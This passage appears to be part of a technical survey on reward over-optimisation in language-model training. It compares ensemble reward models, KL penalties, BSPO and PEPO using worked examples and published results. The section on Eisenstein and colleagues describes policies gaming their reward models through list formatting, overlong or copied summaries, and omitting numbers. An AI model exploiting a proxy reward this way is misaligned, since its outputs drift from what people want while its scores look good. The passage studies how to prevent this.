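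*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such errors in any model. It calls a model exploitable if the model ranks one policy above another when the real environment would reverse the order. In the worked example, the model ranks x = 0.5 above x = 0.25, although the true rewards are 0 and 0.125. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the set of policies is large. The definition counts reversals of any size, so the result alone doesn't show how much reward a policy would lose. For a weaker definition, the paper derives a "safe horizon", a planning length within which exploitation can be avoided. This is also a hard limit, but it restricts the length of the plan and doesn't depend on detecting the model's errors.

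## Reward models for language models: worst case against soft penalty

A language model trained on a learned reward can also exploit the reward model's errors, which researchers call over-optimisation or reward hacking. Developers first show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which answer each person prefers. They use these choices to train a reward model to score answers. A lead of 1 point corresponds to a predicted 73 per cent chance that a person will prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a lead of 3 points corresponds to 95 per cent. Developers then train the language model, which is the policy, to write answers with high scores.

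Here the policy needs no learned model of the world. Each action adds one token (a word or part of a word) to the text, so the next state is known exactly. The reward model usually scores only the complete answer, so the whole answer works like a single decision.

Asking people to judge every stage of training would be expensive, so *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) uses a substitute introduced by Gao and colleagues. A large "gold" reward model replaces the human judges and labels the pairs of answers from which smaller reward models learn. The policy trains only on the smaller models' scores, and researchers then score its answers with the gold model. If the training score keeps rising while the gold score falls, the policy is over-optimising.

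Developers usually also subtract a penalty from the reward for drifting from the starting model, called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty. For each token, the penalty is a weight times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. If a token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.5, the logarithm is 6.2, so a weight of 0.01 subtracts 0.06 from the reward and a weight of 0.2 subtracts 1.24. The penalty applies to any change in the policy, whether or not the reward model is reliable there.

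### One dissenting model or none

Coste and colleagues compared three ways to combine the scores of five reward models: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a soft penalty of λ times the variance of the scores. Suppose a good answer has a true reward of 1, and all five models score it correctly. Two bad answers each have a true reward of −1. Four of the five models overrate the first bad answer, and all five overrate the second.

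| Answer | Scores | Mean | Mean − 0.5 × variance | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bad, four models overrate it | 3, 3, 3, 3, −1 | 2.2 | 0.92 | −1 |
| Bad, all five overrate it | 2.8, 2.9, 3, 3.1, 3.2 | 3 | 2.99 | 2.8 |

When only one of the five models gives the bad answer a low score, that answer still wins under the mean. It loses clearly under the minimum but only narrowly under the soft penalty, where it would score 1.94 and win if λ were 0.1. When all five models overrate the bad answer, it wins under every rule. The soft penalty would need a λ above 100 to change that, and the minimum has no parameter to adjust.

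With the minimum, a low score from any one model can also rule out an answer. If an answer has a true reward of 3 but one model wrongly scores it −1, its scores match those in the second row, and the minimum ranks it below the answer worth 1.

### The direct comparison in 2023

Coste and colleagues trained reward models with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters and the gold model 7 billion. The five members of each ensemble learned from the same data and started from the same pretrained language model. They differed only in the order of the data and the starting weights of the final scoring layer. In some experiments, the researchers made 25 per cent of the labels wrong, to match roughly how often human annotators disagree.

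They tested two ways of optimising the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the language model. Reinforcement learning with PPO updates the language model many times.

| Rule | Best-of-n, up to 12,500 answers | PPO without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Over-optimised when labels were noisy | Not conservative, so one overrating model can still mislead it |
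| Ensemble minimum | No over-optimisation | Less over-optimisation, but some remained |
| Mean − λ × variance | No over-optimisation | Less over-optimisation, but some remained |

With best-of-n, the ensembles improved the final gold score over single reward models by up to about 30 per cent when the labels were clean, and by up to about 75 per cent when they were noisy. With PPO, a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped the remaining over-optimisation under both cautious rules without notably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which substantially reduced performance. The ensemble therefore allowed the policy to move further from the starting model before its answers got worse.

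Best-of-n may have been easier to protect because it has a built-in limit. An answer has to appear among the n samples to be chosen, so it can become at most n times as likely as before. Prinster and colleagues place a similar cap on a new policy. PPO has no such limit and can turn a very rare answer into the usual one.

The minimum and the soft penalty performed about equally well. With 44-million-parameter reward models, noisy labels and best-of-n, policies using the mean, the minimum and the soft penalty beat those using single reward models on 57.8, 58.3 and 58.2 per cent of prompts respectively. With 7-million-parameter models and PPO, the figures were 50.8, 57.9 and 59.0 per cent, with standard deviations of nearly 4 points. Under PPO, averaging the scores gained almost nothing, and penalising disagreement mattered more than the choice between the minimum and the soft penalty.

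The soft penalty also seemed easy to tune. Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable values of λ worked, whereas only a narrow range worked on the walking robot. Ensembles of four and five models performed similarly, and both usually did better than ensembles of three.

They also measured the variance among the reward models' scores for the policy's answers during PPO. With noisy labels, it rose to about 2.5 times its starting value when the policy maximised the mean score, but to only about 1.2 times under the soft penalty with λ = 0.1. The penalty therefore kept the policy to answers on which the models agreed.

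Validation loss was little help in predicting which reward models would be over-optimised. In one set of best-of-n runs, the model with the highest loss was not over-optimised, while others with lower losses were.

### Errors that all the reward models share

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences instead of labels from a gold model, and their results were less favourable. They suspected that reward models built on the same pretrained language model would make similar mistakes. To test this, they pretrained five versions of T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each version five times on preference data, so that they could compare ensembles whose members shared their pretraining with ensembles whose members did not.

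The reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary held-out data, but they often disagreed about which of many answers was best. Given 64 summaries of the same Reddit post, two 3-billion-parameter reward models picked the same one 43 per cent of the time if they shared their pretraining, and 26 per cent if they did not.

A reward model gave the summaries it ranked highest an average score of 2.88. Models with the same pretraining gave those summaries an average of 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35. The overestimate therefore looks less than half as large when it is measured against models with the same pretraining as when it is measured against models with different pretraining. The true overestimate could be larger still, since all these models were trained on the same preferences.

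Combining reward models that were pretrained differently helped on both summaries and helpful answers. The table shows how often a larger T5 reward model scored the best-of-n answer above one from the starting policy.

| Task and reward model size | Single model | Mean | Mean − standard deviation | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5% | 72.1% | 73.1% | 72.7% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 90.0% | 89.5% | 88.3% |
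| Helpfulness, 220 million | 72.7% | 75.2% | 74.8% | 74.1% |
| Helpfulness, 3 billion | 77.9% | 81.6% | 79.7% | 79.2% |

The minimum beat the mean only on summaries with the smallest models. On helpfulness with the largest models, the mean gained 3.7 points over a single model, while the minimum, the worst-case rule, gained 1.3. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives, although the differences between rules were small.

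The minimum is also sensitive to constant offsets between reward models. Preference data only determine the difference between two answers' scores, so a reward model can add any constant to all its scores for a prompt without changing its predictions. If one model adds 10 to every score, and that is enough to keep its scores above the others', it has no effect on the minimum. The offset also distorts the standard deviation, but it doesn't change which answer has the highest mean. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed this by training each model to keep the average of the two scores in each pair close to zero.

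Reinforcement learning led to more exploitation than best-of-n. The next table shows the larger model's score for policies trained on the smallest helpfulness models. A lower KL weight lets the policy drift further. Both ensembles have members with different pretraining.

| KL weight | Single model | Mean | Mean − standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.51 | 1.34 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.75 | 1.70 |
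| 0.025 | −0.35 | 1.22 | 0.64 |

The policy trained on a single reward model got worse at each reduction in the weight. Policies trained on ensembles could drift further and still improve, but they also got worse at a weight of 0.025. Subtracting the standard deviation, which was meant to add caution, made that decline steeper. With 3-billion-parameter reward models at the same weight, the mean and the soft penalty scored almost the same, at 2.55 and 2.53.

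Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for habits that the policies had picked up to raise their scores. They identified five that the ensemble did not prevent:

- Helpful answers turned into lists. About 8 per cent of the answers in the preference data had this format, compared with roughly half after training on the ensemble.
- Summaries of Reddit posts became twice as long.
- These summaries also copied much longer passages from the original post.
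- When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became very short.
- They also left out numbers, which removed one way of being wrong.

People may slightly prefer longer summaries, and the reward models had learned this. But the policy exaggerated the preference far beyond what was in the data, and every reward model in the ensemble kept giving it high scores. This is the kind of blind spot shown in the last row of the worked example. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data.

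A separate language model, which had not been trained on the preference data, detected more exploitation than the larger T5 reward model did. A judge trained on the same preferences can share the reward models' errors. In the gold-model experiments, a fault in the gold model would not count as an error, because the gold model defines what a good answer is.

Pretraining five language models takes a lot of compute, so later work looked for less compute-intensive ways to make ensemble members differ. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that put several scoring layers on one shared network, and others that give each member its own low-rank adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a fixed network. It cites a comparison in which the adapters worked better against reward hacking. That result fits the results for robots, where output heads on a shared network also gave poor estimates of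 uncertainty. But adapters on the same pretrained model still share its pretraining.

### Limiting the policy to supported tokens

More recent work uses information other than disagreement. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each token would be in the reward model's training data. Its method, BSPO (behavior-supported policy optimization), adds a second output to the reward model that predicts the next token in that data. A token counts as unsupported if its predicted probability is at most 1 in 10,000.

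BSPO trains the value network to assign a value of −15, lower than any reward in its tests, to the state after an unsupported token. The language model can still finish the answer, but it learns to avoid the token. Supported tokens carry no extra penalty. The rule therefore resembles MOReL's halt state, except that its threshold is based on how familiar an action is rather than on disagreement.

Dai and colleagues tested whether this boundary separates reliable scores from unreliable ones. They paired answers from ordinary PPO training with answers from the starting model, and counted how often the reward model and the gold model preferred the same answer. Across three reward model sizes, the two models agreed on 72 to 76 per cent of pairs with only supported tokens and 58 to 62 per cent of pairs with unsupported tokens, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

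The boundary is useful, but the reward model was still wrong on about a quarter of the supported pairs. The theorem guarantees that the method finds the supported policy the reward model scores highest, but people may prefer a different one. A policy could still overuse lists, for example, because if 8 per cent of the answers in the data are lists, the tokens that begin a list are probably far above the threshold.

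Dai and colleagues compared BSPO with the ensemble minimum and the soft penalty, using ensembles of four reward models. The reward models had between 774 million and 2.7 billion parameters, and the gold model had 8 billion. BSPO reached the highest gold score at all three sizes, while most of the other methods over-optimised. Policies trained with the soft penalty gave answers close to the maximum length, as did those trained with PPO without a safeguard, while policies trained with the minimum gave shorter ones. On a smaller dataset, where the reward model was less accurate, the policy trained with the minimum over-optimised too.

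They also ran a test with GPT-4o as the judge instead of a gold model. The table shows how often each policy beat the starting model.

| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without an ensemble or BSPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Ensemble minimum | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

The minimum prevented the decline under PPO, but after 158 steps its policy was barely better than the starting model. BSPO's results show that the same preference data could support more improvement. The minimum may have scored good answers too low, or the four ensemble members may have shared errors that misdirected the policy. The results don't distinguish between these explanations, and this test did not include the soft penalty.

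BSPO's threshold was fairly easy to set, since values from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million worked well. The policy improved more slowly at 1 in 1,000 and at 1 in 10 million. Dai and colleagues suggest that the high threshold excluded some good tokens and the low one let through some unfamiliar ones.

BSPO also let the policy drift further from the starting model without over-optimising than a KL penalty did. A KL penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model, which may not be where the reward model has data. But BSPO depends on that data covering the prompts used in training. For an entirely unfamiliar prompt, there may be no supported answer for the reward model to score reliably.

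### The ensemble minimum without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preferences without building a separate reward model. It raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. The change in an answer's probability from the starting model acts as an implied reward. DPO can also over-optimise, meaning that its training loss keeps improving while the answers get worse.

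*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) applies the ensemble minimum to this kind of training. Its method, PEPO (pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimization), divides the preference data into separate parts and trains one low-rank adapter on each. It then takes the lowest probability that any member gives each answer and rescales the results so that they add up to 100 per cent. The example below shows how two members might combine if we leave out a correction factor for each member.

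| Answer | Member 1 | Member 2 | Lower of the two | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | 40% | 73% |
| B | 40% | 5% | 5% | 9% |
| C | 10% | 55% | 10% | 18% |

The combined policy favours A, to which both members assign a high probability. Member 2 gives C its highest probability, but member 1 gives C a low one, which reduces its combined probability to 18 per cent.

Nobody can list every possible answer to calculate these probabilities, so PEPO can draw an answer from one member and accept it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any member gives that answer, divided by the probability the chosen member gives it. If member 1 proposes B, PEPO accepts it with probability 5/40. Overall, PEPO accepts 55 per cent of proposals in this example, and it needs more attempts when the members disagree more. A faster version applies the minimum to each token instead of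 the whole answer.

Barla and colleagues prove a guarantee for PEPO on tasks with a finite list of prompts and answers. As in pessimistic value iteration, the data need to cover only the comparison policy's answers, not every possible answer. Suppose the best policy always gives an answer that makes up 10 per cent of the data, while the rarest answer makes up 0.1 per cent. The coverage term in PEPO's bound is 1/0.1 = 10. The corresponding term for DPO is 1/0.001 = 1,000, because DPO might overrate the rarest answer.

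The proof requires the number of members to be 3.5 times the logarithm of (prompts × answers² / allowed probability of failure). With 1,000 prompts, 1,000 possible answers and a 5 per cent chance of failure, that is 84 members. In the experiments, two or three were enough to stop performance from falling during training. Using more made the results worse on two of the models, because each member then had less data. In SAC-N, every network learns from the full dataset, so adding networks does not reduce the data each one gets.

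Barla and colleagues compared PEPO with two other cautious versions of DPO on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of written instructions. The table shows how often each trained model beat its starting model at the method's best stage of training.

| Starting model | PEPO | χ²PO | DPO with supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

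The guarantees for the other two methods require knowing how the answers in the data were generated. This was not known here because the answers came from many different language models. PEPO does not need this knowledge. But the table does not show how much of PEPO's advantage comes from taking the minimum and how much from combining several models.

Generating an answer also takes longer with PEPO than with DPO, and PEPO produces a rule for combining several models instead of a single trained model. Barla and colleagues therefore consider it suitable only for the last stage of training. The combined models are trained on different preferences, which should make some of their errors differ, but they all start from the same pretrained model and may still share mistakes inherited from it.
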